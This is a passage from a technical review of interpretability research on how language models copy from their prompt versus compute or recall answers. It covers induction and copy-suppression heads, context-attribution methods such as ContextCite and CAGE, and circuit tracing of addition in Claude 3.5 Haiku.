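In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training. Models with at least two layers improved abruptly on this measure after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and their induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, hardly improved. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models improved too.

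The models improved, but they also made an error typical of copying. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name came up again, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs" until then.

This evidence was much stronger for small models than for large ones. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their full-scale models and relied mainly on the two changes happening together. They acknowledged that both changes could have had a common cause, such as the models learning at that point to combine heads across layers in general.

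Yin and Steinhardt later tested 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on a different kind of in-context learning. Each prompt gave ten solved examples of a task, such as words paired with their translations, followed by a new question. Besides induction heads, they studied function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. To find these, they shuffled the answers in the examples so the prompt no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

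The two sets of heads barely overlapped, but function-vector heads also tended to have high induction scores, so a simple ablation can't cleanly separate their effects. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as they did when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads but keeping the top induction heads did much more damage. On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the difference became less clear as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from their different definitions of in-context learning.

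When a prompt includes a note that gives the answer, a head with a high induction score may still contribute something other than that answer. Removing the head could lower the logit for 95 because the model loses the information that the task is addition. The results don't show that induction heads are unimportant for copying a note, because the prompts gave solved examples and not the answer to the new question.

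Even for plain copying, a high induction score doesn't guarantee that a head matters. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small models whose best induction heads scored between 0.87 and 0.98. Removing the top head clearly reduced copying in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, but had a weak or undetectable effect in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. Copying may therefore depend on parts of the model that an induction score doesn't measure.

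Godey and Artzi's copy-paste models, published in October 2026, show that the number of induction heads is also a poor guide to how well a model copies. These models have an additional output component that can point to an earlier position and reproduce the token there. The probability of the next token $v$ is a mixture,

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\, p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda_t\, p_{\text{CP}}(v),$$

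where $p_{\text{LM}}$ comes from the ordinary unembedding and $p_{\text{CP}}$ from the pointer. The pointer spreads its weight over earlier positions and adds up the weights of those that hold the same token. The gate $\lambda_t$ ranges from 0 to 1, and the model learns from ordinary text when to open it.

In tests with repeated random sequences, the copy-paste versions of 1.7-billion-parameter models had four heads that scored above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary versions. With full attention, the copy-paste versions still predicted the second copy almost perfectly at every length tested. The ordinary full-attention model got worse as the sequences grew longer, and at 1,024 tokens it did worse than a uniform guess. Godey and Artzi conclude that the pointer takes over work that ordinary models spread across many heads.

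A copy gate measures how much of the probability came through the pointer, but that wouldn't settle whether the note supplied the 95. The model could add 36 and 59 in its earlier layers and then point to the note's 95 because that is the number it was about to write. It could also copy the 95 through its remaining induction heads while the gate stayed shut.

### Heads that suppress copying

Some heads do the opposite of an induction head. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of these in GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They call it L10H7, for head 7 in layer 10. When the model reads "All's fair in love and", it handles the next word as follows:

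1. Earlier components predict "love", a word already in the text.
2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for the right word, "war".

The researchers tested how much of the head's behavior this explains by deleting everything it did except attending to tokens the model was already predicting and lowering their logits. The remaining behavior reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text. They could not say exactly when or how strongly the head becomes active.

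Suppression makes ablation understate a copying head's contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copying head adds 4 to the logit for 9 and a suppression head responds by subtracting 1.5. Removing the copying head also stops the subtraction, because there is nothing left to suppress, so the logit falls by 2.5 rather than 4.

McDougall and colleagues measured this in a task where GPT-2 small has to end a sentence with the right name. In one example, John and Mary are at a shop, Mary hands someone some milk, and the missing name is "John". Three heads copy "John" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed them, later heads compensated for part of the loss. The end of suppression accounted for 39% of that compensation, and other mechanisms, including the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda warn about, accounted for the rest.

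### False statements against stored facts

The effects of copying and suppression heads are easier to see when the prompt contradicts something the model already knows. Experiments with such prompts compare copying with recall, so they don't directly test copying against computation, but they use the same logic as a note of 87.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models prompts that stated a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital. They made 62,992 prompts by pairing countries with other countries' capitals. Pythia-1.4B, from a series of open models built for research, answered with the city in the prompt 26% of the time and with the true capital 43% of the time. Larger models in the series, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the true capital more often. Models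 also gave the true capital more often for countries that appeared often in the training data.

To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the unembedding vectors for the two cities and subtracted one result from the other. This gives the head's direct contribution to the difference between the two logits. They picked one head that favoured the true capital and one that favoured the city in the prompt, and multiplied each head's output by a constant $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 1$ leaves the model unchanged.

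Setting $\alpha$ to −0.7 for the head that favoured the true capital made the model give the city in the prompt 86.2% of the time and the true capital only 4% of the time. A negative constant doesn't just switch the head off but makes it push against the answer it used to support, so this result overstates the head's normal influence. Moving answers the other way was harder, and the researchers could raise the share of true capitals only from 43% to 50%.

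The head turned out to be specialised, with weights that mostly promoted words related to geography. When Yu and colleagues tested the same change on CounterFact, a collection of true and false statements on many subjects, the model gave both kinds of answer less often and gave more answers that were neither.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used CounterFact prompts that state a false fact and then repeat the sentence without its last word, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Across 10,000 such prompts, the true word (here "Apple") ranked above the false one ("Google") in 4% of cases for GPT-2 small and 30% for Pythia-6.9B.

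In GPT-2 small, a few heads strongly promoted the false word, and two, including L10H7, opposed it. Both groups attended to the false word. The two opposing heads worked mainly by lowering the logit for the false word, "Google", and did little to raise the logit for the true word, "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by 5, the true word outscored the false one in 50% of cases. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B also brought the rate to 50%.

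These heads suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied statement is true, so "fact-recalling heads" would be a misleading name. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) strengthened the heads when the prompt contained a true statement instead of a false one. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, this should have done no harm. But GPT-2 small gave the right answer less than 90% of the time at $\alpha = 5$ and less than 70% at $\alpha = 10$. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at $\alpha = 10$, and its wrong answers were mostly words such as "the" and "also". The heads would presumably also suppress copying from a note that correctly gives 95.

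Campregher and colleagues also found that many answers classed as recalled could have been copied from elsewhere in the prompt. In 62% of the prompts for GPT-2 small, the subject of the sentence contained the right answer, as "Microsoft Office" does when the question is who makes it. When the opposing heads were strengthened tenfold, the model gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the rest. For 45% of the rest, it gave neither the true nor the false word. Blocking one source had often just moved the copying to another, so there is good reason to keep the right digits out of the operands in a test with notes.

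The second replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), found another flaw in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts for which the true answer was the model's first choice when the false statement was left out. For GPT-2 small, this was true of only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. After filtering the prompts properly, Dotsinski and colleagues still reproduced the main findings for both models.

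They then varied the format. The table gives the percentage of GPT-2 small's answers that were true, counting only those that matched the true or the false word.

| Prompt format | Unchanged model | Opposing heads' attention × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Review:", then the sentence repeated | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Redefine:", then the sentence repeated | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| "Validate:", then the sentence repeated | 6.3% | 50.2% |
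| "Redefine:", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Replacing the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", helped the true answer about as much as strengthening the heads did. Induction heads work on the pattern A B … A, which a repeated sentence creates, so the original prompts strongly encouraged copying. The 94.0% overstates the result because it excludes about 1,400 of the 4,329 answers, which were neither the true word nor the copied one. Of all the answers, 64% were true.

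The heads that matter also change with the subject and the model. In GPT-2 small, strengthening the two heads made the true answer more likely than the false word for cars, computers and telecoms, where product names often include the maker's name, but the false word remained more likely in all other categories. Campregher and colleagues found that some heads in Pythia-6.9B favour the false word in one category and the true word in another. One head favoured the false word for locations but the true word for languages, and its average effect over the whole data set was close to zero.

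Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from Meta, had only one head that stood out for promoting the false word. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true word, raised the share of true answers from 15% to just 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't tell whether more heads were involved in this model or their method had failed to find the right ones. Llama 3.1 8B is also small by current standards, and a list of heads found in one model shouldn't be expected to apply to another.

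### Looking for the heads that copy a note

These results suggest how to test whether heads copy the note in the addition example. Induction scores give a list of candidates, but the decisive measurements have to come from the prompts of interest, starting with those where the note is wrong. A head copies from the note if it meets three conditions:

1. At "=", it attends to the number in the note.
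2. Its direct contribution raises whichever digit the note contains, so that a note of 87 raises 8 and a note of 42 raises 4. It should do this much less for a sentence such as "A colleague is 87 years old".
3. Weakening it makes the model give the note's number less often, and weakening randomly chosen heads in the same layer does not.

Campregher and colleagues used random heads as a baseline and found that GPT-2 small still gave mostly false answers when those heads were strengthened up to tenfold. Weakening a head is safer than reversing its sign. The researcher should also count how often the model gives neither number, since a damaged model can stop copying without becoming more likely to add.

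After finding such heads with wrong notes, the researcher can check whether they behave the same way when the note is right. If they attend to the 95 and raise the logit for 9, the note contributed to the answer. Finding no such heads is much weaker evidence that the model did the sum.

One reason is that the note may contain the answer in another form, such as "ninety-five" for 95. Induction scores favour heads that copy token by token, since random tokens can't be copied in any other way. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes other heads that copy whole words by their meaning and are responsible for tasks such as translating a word. The two kinds work independently. When Feucht and colleagues removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Turning "ninety-five" into 95 resembles translation,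 so it may well rely on heads with unremarkable induction scores. If such a head passes on the meaning "ninety-five" and a later MLP converts it into digits, the head's direct contribution may also be misleading, because its own output may hardly raise the logit for 9.

A model can also spread copying over many heads. If ten heads each add 0.4 to the logit for 9, they add 4 together, but removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Removing heads in groups helps if the researcher also removes random groups of the same size for comparison, as Yin and Steinhardt did. However, the number of possible groups is enormous, and averaging over many prompts can hide heads whose role depends on the kind of question.

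The hardest case is a copying head that is active but doesn't determine the answer. If the note contains 87, the head may raise the logit for 8 while the model still writes 95, because the sum contributes more. If the note contains 95, the head looks the same as it would if the model had copied the answer. Removing the head is then no more conclusive than deleting the note, so this case also requires comparing four prompts, with both the note and the sum, only the note, only the sum, and neither.

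## Attributing an answer to words in the prompt

A copied answer must come from the note, however many heads carry it. Context attribution scores each part of the prompt by how much it contributed to the output, without examining the heads. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which looks for the parts that caused the model to produce a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for parts that support the statement. Only contributive attribution can help to detect copying, because a note containing 95 supports the answer 95 even if the model ignored the note.

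### Removing one part at a time

The simplest method is to remove one part of the prompt and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to 95, its log-odds are $g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the leave-one-out score of part $i$ is

$$s_i = g(\text{full prompt}) - g(\text{prompt without part } i).$$

In the prompt "A colleague got 95. 36+59=", the parts of interest are the note about the colleague and the numbers 36 and 59. The table gives invented log-odds for the answer 95 from a model that can only copy, a model that can only add, and a model that can do either. Log-odds of 4 correspond to a probability of about 98%, and −5 to less than 1%.

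| Removed from the prompt | Can only copy | Can only add | Can do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Note | −5 | 4 | 4 |
| 36 | 4 | −5 | 4 |
| 59 | 4 | −5 | 4 |
| 36 and 59 | 4 | −5 | 4 |
| Note and 36 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Note and 59 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Note, 36 and 59 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Removing text can change the meaning of what remains. Deleting 36 leaves "+59=", which looks like a different question, so it is better to replace 36 with a blank. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that describes John, then Charlie, then what "he" sometimes does. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John.

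For the model that can only copy, the note scores 9 and each operand scores 0, while for the model that can only add, these scores are reversed. Comparing the note's score with the operands' scores therefore helps distinguish copying from computing. Finding that some words in the prompt mattered is not evidence of copying, because a computed answer depends on the prompt as strongly as a copied one does.

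Even this comparison can mislead if the note repeats the question, as in "36+59=95. 36+59=". An attention head that matches several tokens at once may find the earlier answer partly by matching the 36. Removing 36 from the question can then break the match, which gives 36 a high score even though the model only copied. Changing 36 to 48 in both places while leaving the 95 distinguishes copying from adding, because a model that copies still answers 95 and one that adds answers 107.

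Leave-one-out needs an extra run of the model for every part, which takes a lot of compute for long documents. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates all the scores to within a chosen error. The number of runs it needs depends on that error but not on the number of parts. Its estimates were accurate in tests on Llama-3.2-1B. But for the model that can either copy the answer or compute it, even exact leave-one-out scores are all zero.

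### Fitting a linear model to many removals

ContextCite removes many parts at once and works out afterwards how much each one mattered:

1. Divide the context into $d$ parts, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random vector $v$ of zeros and ones, and build a prompt that keeps only the parts marked 1. Each part has an even chance of staying.
3. Record $g(v)$, the log-odds of the original response given that prompt.
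4. Repeat this $n$ times and fit a linear model to the results.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl(g(v_j) - b - w \cdot v_j\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| ,$$

and the weight $w_i$ is the score of part $i$. The last term pushes small weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few parts matter for any one statement. This saves a lot of computing. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough.

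Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the top-scoring sentences and measuring how much less probable the response became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. On question answering and news summaries, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and average attention. Attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini. ContextCite's predictions were less accurate when the parts were single words, possibly because words depend on one another more than sentences do. This is a concern for sums such as 36 + 59, where the answer depends on both numbers together.

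With a prompt this short, a researcher can run all eight combinations in the table. If we leave out the penalty, each part's weight is the average log-odds when that part is included minus the average when it is removed.

| Part | Can only copy | Can only add | Can do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 9 | 0 | 6.75 |
| 36 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 59 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

For the model that can either copy the answer or add the operands, the fit detects the note that leave-one-out missed, because some of the eight prompts contain the note but lack an operand. The note's larger weight doesn't show that the model relied on it more. The note is enough on its own, while each operand is useless without the other, so the note would get a weight of 6.75 even if the model, given the full prompt, had ignored it and added the operands.

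The linear model also fits this case badly. It predicts log-odds of −0.5 when the researcher removes only the note, but the true value is 4. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such failures when many parts contain the same information, and they recommend holding out a few ablated prompts to check the predictions.

### Removing the note and the operands together

The model that can either copy or compute gives an overdetermined answer, since the note or the sum alone would have been enough. Only joint removals reveal this. Removing either the note or 36 changes nothing, but removing both lowers the log-odds from 4 to −5.

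Joint removals show which routes the model could take, but not which one it took. The last column of the first table would be the same for a model that adds only when there is no note and for one that copies only when an operand is missing.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often redundancy hides a source in real documents. They gave four models six pages in which the fact needed to answer a question appeared more than once, such as in a chart and in a sentence describing it. Between 76% and 94% of the models' correct answers survived when the researchers masked the location that the benchmark listed as the source. Of the correct answers, 41–56% survived that mask but failed when the researchers masked every known location. Each model contributed only 25 to 32 such answers, but the effect was large in all four, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol.

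ContextCite divided the credit among the copies. The listed passage ranked 13th on average, compared with 2.7 for facts that appeared only once, and received about a third of the usual score. Yuan and colleagues recommend finding all the copies and masking them together, but they stress that this can't show which copy the model read. The relevant words are also harder to find in arithmetic, because a search for 95 won't turn up 36 and 59, the numbers that add up to it.

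Some methods give redundant sources a score of zero by design. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score each part $C_i$ by its conditional mutual information with the output $\hat T$,

$$I(C_i;\, \hat T \mid C_{\setminus i}),$$

which is the information it provides about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. This keeps repetition from inflating a source's importance. But they also prove that two exact duplicates both score zero. If the prompt contained the same note twice, neither copy would get any credit, even in a model that can only copy. A score of zero here means that the part is replaceable, which is different from unused.

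### Gradients and hidden states

A gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model. It measures how fast the log-probability of the answer would change if a token's embedding changed slightly. A common score for token $t$ adds up the absolute values over the $k$ dimensions of its embedding $e_t$:

$$\sum_k \left| \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial e_{t,k}} \right| .$$

When the model is already confident, the effect of changing a token slightly is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. The slope of $\log p$ with respect to the log-odds is $1-p$, or about 0.018 when the log-odds are 4. Extrapolating from that slope gives a fall in $\log p$ of $9 \times 0.018 \approx 0.16$ when the log-odds drop by 9, but the actual fall is about 5. The factor $1-p$ is the same for every token, so it doesn't change their order, but it does make a small gradient weak evidence that a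 token is unimportant.

Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over a series of steps from neutral embeddings to the real ones. All the prompt's embeddings change together, so the method can detect a source that removing parts of the prompt one at a time would miss. However, the credit it gives to the note and to the operands depends on which takes effect first during these steps. The intermediate embeddings also don't correspond to actual words, and the model may respond to them oddly.

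Instead of measuring effects on the output, Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024), in *Peering into the Mind of Language Models*, compare hidden states, which are the activations at one layer. They run the document, the question and the answer through the model together. An answer token $a_i$ counts as copied if its activation is similar enough to that of some document token $d_j$:

$$\max_j \cos\bigl(h_{a_i}, h_{d_j}\bigr) > \theta .$$

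One way to find the source of a longer passage is to average the model's activations over it and look for the stretch of the document with the most similar average.

QuoteSum is a collection of answers that people wrote by combining exact quotations. The method identified the quoted tokens in these answers with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). GPT-4, when prompted to mark the quotations, scored 0.90. On a harder collection, built from commercial search engines' responses, the method found the right source paragraph about 78% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4 and 92% for people.

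However, the tested models only read these answers and did not write any of them. The results therefore show that activations can be used to match a quotation to its source, but not where a model got an answer it wrote itself. For the larger models, layer 0 worked best for finding the source paragraph. An activation at that layer depends only on which token it represents, so comparing activations amounts to comparing strings. Later layers helped the method choose between several occurrences of the same string.

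The model's internal representations of the 95 in an answer and the 95 in a note will probably be similar whether the model copied the number or did the sum. This similarity is therefore only corroborating evidence of copying, even though it comes from inside the model.

### Influence through the model's own output

When the model writes out its steps, as in "36+59=95. Answer: 95", scores for the prompt alone can miss that the model copied the final 95 from the previous step. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with a response that gives someone's year of birth and then their age. ContextCite may find no source for the age, because the model can work it out from its previous sentence.

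Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that follows influence through the output:

1. For each sentence the model wrote, use any attribution method to score all the text before it, including the model's own earlier sentences.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1.
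3. Multiply the influences along every path from the prompt to the final answer, and add up the paths.

If the matrix $A$ holds the direct influences, the total influences are

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

Suppose the influences on "36+59=95" are 0.2 from the note and 0.4 from each operand, and the influences on "Answer: 95" are 0.1 from the note and 0.9 from the sentence before it. The note's total influence on the final answer is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, and each operand's is $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$. If we counted only direct influence, the note would be the only part of the prompt with any effect. These influences form an attribution graph whose nodes are pieces of text, unlike feature-level graphs, which trace influence inside the network.

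Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on school word problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. A good method should divide the credit roughly evenly among the original sentences. CAGE increased the share of original sentences that scored in the expected range in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With a simple removal method on Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 0.19 to 0.44, which still left more than half of the original sentences with too much or too little credit. A method does well on this test by crediting the sentences that a solver needs, which may not be the ones the model used. In separate tests, though, removing the sentences that CAGE ranked highest lowered the probability of the original output faster than removing those ranked highest by direct influence.

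The second step makes CAGE hard to use for detecting copying. Since the influences always add up to 1, CAGE attributes the entire answer to the prompt even if the model recalled it from its weights. This scaling can also turn the near-zero scores of an overdetermined answer into large shares. Discarding negative scores hides cases where part of the prompt pushed against the answer, as a wrong note might. Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as a simplified model of how influence spreads through the text, not as a description of the network's computation.

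### When the model already knows the answer

Knowledge in the weights can hide a document's contribution, just as the ability to add hides a note's contribution. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. To control what the models knew, they fine-tuned three open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on cybersecurity documents and compared each with its original version. Without context, fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

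The researchers paired each of their 1,987 test questions with six passages, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents they had held back. They applied ContextCite and three other methods: AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out; TracLLM, which combines leave-one-out with a score for each passage on its own; and TokenShapley, which compares hidden states.

They argue that the rank of a passage that supports the answer shouldn't depend on whether the model also knows its contents. Yet agreement between the original and fine-tuned models' rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3 on average, so the least consistent methods did little better than chance. Scores from the three methods that remove text shifted downwards after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. Comparing these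 results with those from models fine-tuned on unrelated documents would help show how much of the change in ranking came from knowing the answers.

Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to label each passage as familiar from training or new, treating a low score as a sign of familiarity. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because the correct label depends only on where the passage came from. A model may still use a passage that repeats information from its training, so even a perfect detector of use could fail this test.

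Scoring a passage on its own doesn't avoid the problem. TracLLM's version compares the response $R$ to a question $Q$ with and without the passage $S$,

$$\log p(R \mid S, Q) - \log p(R \mid Q),$$

and if the model can answer without help, the second term is already close to zero, its highest possible value. With the sum, the operands are part of the question, which these methods normally leave untouched. Any current model can add 36 and 59, so a correct note will get a low score whether or not the model copied from it. The researcher has to hide an operand as well.

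### Separate circuits for context and memory

Examining the model's components can show more directly whether an answer came from the text or from memory. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied this with 1,000 factual questions, each paired with a short passage. In some passages they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, for instance by moving Seattle's Space Needle to New York, and the models answered from the passage. In others they replaced it with something implausible, such as a dash, and the models answered from memory. They then patched in activations from unrelated prompts to find the components that each kind of answer depended on.

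In Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, disrupting about ten attention heads almost eliminated answers taken from the passage. Disrupting answers from memory took more than 30 heads, and MLPs mattered more. The most important heads for the two kinds of answer overlapped little. Basu and colleagues could also switch a model from one source to the other. On prompts that normally produced answers from memory, strengthening attention to the replacement answer in the passage made the models give that answer 92% of the time. Replacing the output of the main memory MLPs with its average had the same effect 68% of the time.

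In each model, one of the context heads focused so sharply on the answer in the passage that its attention could be used to attribute the model's answer. This located the source better than gradients, text similarity or asking the model. But the head still attended strongly to the replacement answer when the model answered from memory, so its attention shows where an answer appears in the passage, not whether the model used it.

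All the passages contained a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't test cases where the passage agrees with the model's memory. Like the experiments with false capitals, it compares copying with recall rather than with addition.

### What the scores imply about skill

A high removal score for the note is evidence against the skill only if the model gets the answer wrong without the note. A fall in log-odds from 4 to −5 means the model could not produce 95 without the note, at least with that wording. A fall from 13 to 4 gives the same score of 9, but the model still answers 95 with a probability of 98%. The note made the model more confident, but this fall isn't evidence that it can't add. It is therefore important to report the log-odds before and after removal as well as the difference.

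A low score for the note is some evidence of skill if the model gives 95 both with and without the note, but it is no evidence if the model gives 95 in neither case.

High scores for the operands don't show that a model added them. A model that has memorised "36+59=95" also needs both numbers to retrieve the answer, so it produces the same column of log-odds as a model that adds. Even accurate scores on this one prompt can't distinguish the two, so the researcher still needs the tests with new and longer sums.

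## Tracing an answer through internal features

A model that adds 36 and 59 goes through different steps between the prompt and the output from one that recalls a memorised answer. For instance, it might work out that the sum ends in 5. Circuit tracing is meant to recover these intermediate steps for a single output on a single prompt. Like CAGE, it produces an attribution graph, but the nodes are features inside the network instead of sentences. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

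### Building the graph

A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a replacement for the MLP layers that has far more units but uses only a few of them at a time. They call these units features, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6.

The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $x_\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a_\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y_\ell$ are

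$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(E_\ell\, x_\ell), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} D_{k \to \ell}\, a_k ,$$

where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $D$ to minimise the squared difference between $\hat y_\ell$ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

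The match with the original model is far from perfect. For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, it was about 11.5%. When the researchers ran this smaller model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs, the most likely next token was the same as the original's on 50% of test prompts. They left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate this figure.

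A replacement that disagrees with the model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers add back the part of every MLP output that the replacement misses, as an "error node" that affects the output but is left unexplained. They also fix the attention weights and the normalisation factors (which rescale activations) at their values from the original model's run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This agreement is built in, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

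With these quantities fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, and the total input to $t$, are

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between them, including those through attention heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for "the sum ends in 5" receives 3.0 from a feature for "6 plus 9", 0.4 from other features and −0.2 from error nodes. Its total input is 3.2, and it becomes active if its threshold is lower than that. Edges to the output logits work in the same way.

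A graph is useful when either the note or the sum alone would have been enough to produce 95, because it divides up the input that the logit received on that run and can show a contribution from each. If the model had copied the note without adding, the features for the sum should be absent.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, the researchers score each node by its influence on the output along all paths, using the same kind of sum as CAGE, and keep the most influential nodes. This usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and the researchers manually label them and group those with similar roles.

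Computing a graph is quick once the transcoder exists. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times from a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-3 to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. Interpreting a graph takes longer. Lindsey and colleagues usually needed an hour or two to get the overall picture, and more time to test it.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues typically reverse the sign of a group of features and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Part of any agreement is automatic because their procedure holds MLP outputs fixed over the range of layers where they intervene, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

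Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first feature. They also made the same changes in the original model and the corrected replacement model. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers, so short links in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* raises a more general doubt by showing, in a toy model, that a transcoder can turn a many-step circuit into a sum of shallow ones.

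### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The researchers traced the answer to "calc: 36+59=". To label the features active at "=", they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which pairs activated each feature. The graph contained two main kinds of path:

1. For the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". This in turn activates features for "the sum ends in 5".
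2. For the rough size, features for the approximate operands activate one for "about 36 plus about 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92".

Together these favour 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. A path of intermediate precision also contributes.

The feature for "6 plus 9" is a lookup feature, an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such a step. Before the threshold, a feature that reads the two operands directly receives a sum of one term for each, $f(x)+g(y)$. Suppose it is meant to detect sums equal to 5, so that it is active for 1+4 and 2+3. Since

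$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)],$$

it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which have different sums. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't come straight from the operands and requires an intermediate step. Copying 95 from a note needs no such step. Recalling a whole answer doesn't either, because a single feature could respond to 36+59 alone. Haiku's lookup feature responds to every pair with the right last digits.

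The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened and the size path stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6+6 would suggest. Reversing the features for the approximate operands weakened the size path but not the last-digit path.

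The best evidence that Haiku hadn't simply stored the answer to 36+59 is that the same "6 plus 9" lookup feature was active in texts that contain no such question, where a stored answer would be little use. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count from 1959, so the year of publication should be 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

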